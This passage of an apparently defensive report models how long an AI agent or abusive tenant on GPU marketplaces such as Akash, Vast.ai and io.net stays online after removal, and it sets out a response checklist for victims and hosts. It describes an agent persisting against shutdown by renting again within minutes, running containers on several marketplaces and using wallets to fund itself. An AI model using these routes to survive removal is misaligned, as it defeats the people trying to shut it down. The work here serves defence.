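Removal also takes longer when a complaint has to pass through several firms. Advin Servers (2026), a hosting company, gives a customer 24 hours to respond to an abuse complaint before it suspends the server. It also has to meet deadlines set by the firms that lend it IP addresses. If such a lender took a day to forward a complaint and a GPU host used its full 24 hours, the container would run for 48 hours before anyone had to act. A prompt reply could delay suspension further, because Advin Servers requires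 the customer to respond within 24 hours but not to remove the workload by then.

The slowest removals probably take about as long with GPU hosts as with web hosts, because the delay depends on people who don't answer.

### What happens if the tenant rents again

A removed tenant may find another machine. If each removal takes T hours and each new rental takes r hours, the tenant's container runs for T hours out of every T + r:

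share of time running = T ÷ (T + r)

Ten minutes is a reasonable value for r. An Akash rental can be running in one to three minutes. A Vast.ai instance usually starts within five minutes if it uses a recommended template, but an image new to the machine can take 10 to 60 minutes to download. On its sales page, *Save up to 70% on cloud costs*, io.net advertises a cluster in under two minutes.

People tend to take longer. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) followed websites that sell attacks on other computers after police seized their domains. Many came back. The median time from registering a new domain to getting the site working was eight hours, and the mean was 59 hours. Some operators kept spare domains ready and recovered faster after the second round of seizures than after the first. The table uses eight hours as a slower value for r.

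| Time to remove (T) | Share of time running if r is 10 minutes | If r is 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50% | 2% |
| 56 minutes (fast Akash case) | 85% | 10% |
| 5 hours 10 minutes (fast Vast.ai or io.net case) | 97% | 39% |
| 48 hours | 99.7% | 86% |
| 24 days (slow Akash case) | 99.97% | 99% |

If redeployment (r) takes ten minutes, cutting removal time from 48 hours to about five hours barely helps, because the workload still runs 97% of the time. To reduce that to 50%, the victim and the host would have to notice, trace and stop every new container within ten minutes.

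The result depends only on the ratio of T to r, so slowing the next rental works as well as speeding up removal. If removal still took 48 hours but the tenant needed 48 hours to rent again, its container would also run half the time. Keeping a tenant out for two days is probably more realistic than catching it within ten minutes, at least on a marketplace where a company controls the accounts.

### What the formula leaves out

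The formula assumes that the tenant can resume exactly where it stopped. A container's files may disappear with it, and an agent that has to download its model and repeat lost work needs more than the rental time to recover.

Rentals can also fail because an order attracts no suitable bid or a machine doesn't start. If only one attempt in four succeeded and each took ten minutes, r would average 40 minutes. A tenant evicted ten minutes into each rental would then be running 20% of the time instead of 50%, but one that lasted 48 hours each time would still be running 98.6% of the time.

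The cost of each eviction matters more when evictions are frequent. An Akash tenant keeps its unspent deposit and loses little more than fees. io.net charges for at least one hour when a tenant deletes a cluster and creates a new one. A tenant evicted after ten minutes each time would pay six times the normal price, unless io.net refunded the charge. If the company also blocked the account, the tenant would have to find more money and set up another account, which could increase r from minutes to days.

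The formula also covers only one container at a time. If the agent in the invented case had one container on each marketplace, and each ran independently half the time, at least one would be running for:

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the time

If a responder handles the three complaints one after another, the agent has an even better chance of staying online, because it can keep running in the remaining containers and may be able to rent a replacement.

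### Which combinations make a removal last

Removal can drag on for months if nobody blocks the person who keeps putting the material back. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) tracked PDF files that lure readers to malicious websites. Over the 13-month study, attackers kept uploading new files to the same hosting services, and the abuse of a service lasted about nine months on average. A GPU marketplace that stops a container but leaves the account open risks the same problem.

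| What the responder achieves | What the tenant still has | When it could return |
|---|---|---|
| An Akash host closes the lease | Its wallet, its money and every host | Within minutes |
| The host also blocklists the wallet | The same, except that host | Within minutes, on another machine |
| Vast.ai or io.net stops the container only | Its account and credit | Within minutes |
| The company stops every container, closes the account, cancels its API keys and blocks its credit | Money held elsewhere, and other marketplaces | After it funds a new account or goes elsewhere |
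| Every host or company involved stops its containers, and the source of money is also blocked | Money already converted or deposited elsewhere | Only while that money lasts |
| The removed container held the only copy and the only wallet key | Nothing it can use | Never, unless somebody restores it |

When a tenant on Akash has its own wallet, the most durable result a responder can realistically aim for is to close all its leases at about the same time and cut off whoever funds it. On Vast.ai and io.net, it makes sense to press for full account closure before tracing the money.

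### What to do first

The victim can protect its own server before anyone replies. During an attack, the rest should follow in roughly this order:

1. Block the attacking addresses on the victim's own network, and save the logs with exact times and the time zone.
2. Find the host, the marketplace and the owner of the IP address. On Akash, also look up the wallet's other active leases, but don't delay the first complaint to finish the list.
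3. Write to all of them at once. Ask whoever can reach the container to cut off its traffic immediately, save the evidence, and then stop it.
4. Get the contract closed and the account or wallet blocked. If an Akash lease has a notice period, ask the host to start it the same day and keep the container off in the meantime.
5. Report the source of the money to the marketplace, card company, exchange or stablecoin issuer that can block it. Involve the police if the issuer or exchange needs a legal request.
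6. Check that the container has gone, and watch for the same wallet, payer or attack elsewhere.

Writing to everyone at once saves more time than any other part of this. If three recipients each took a day to refuse, approaching them in turn would waste three days. It also improves the odds. Suppose each of three recipients had a 29% chance of acting, the share of scam sites that went offline within a week. If they decided independently, the chance that at least one would act is:

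1 − 0.71³ ≈ 64%

The parties that can evict a workload may not decide independently, since an internet provider often just forwards the complaint to the host. Still, one precise report can work for all of them. In the scam-site study, 12 hosting providers gave feedback on the reports they received, and a recurring theme was that the organized evidence made the claims quicker to verify.

If the agent isn't attacking anyone, steps 3 to 5 can wait until the responder has found as many of its containers and payment sources as possible. The hosts and companies can then agree to act at the same time, so the agent has less chance to use a surviving container to replace one that was removed. A token-holder vote is worth considering only if hosts keep refusing.

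Confirming from outside that a program is gone takes time, because one failed connection is poor evidence. *BotScan* (2026) probed networks of botnet control servers every two days for 20 days, and the median server answered only one probe in ten. If a live server had a 10% chance of answering each probe, independently of the others, it would miss 29 in a row about 5% of the time. The host's own list of running containers is much better evidence.
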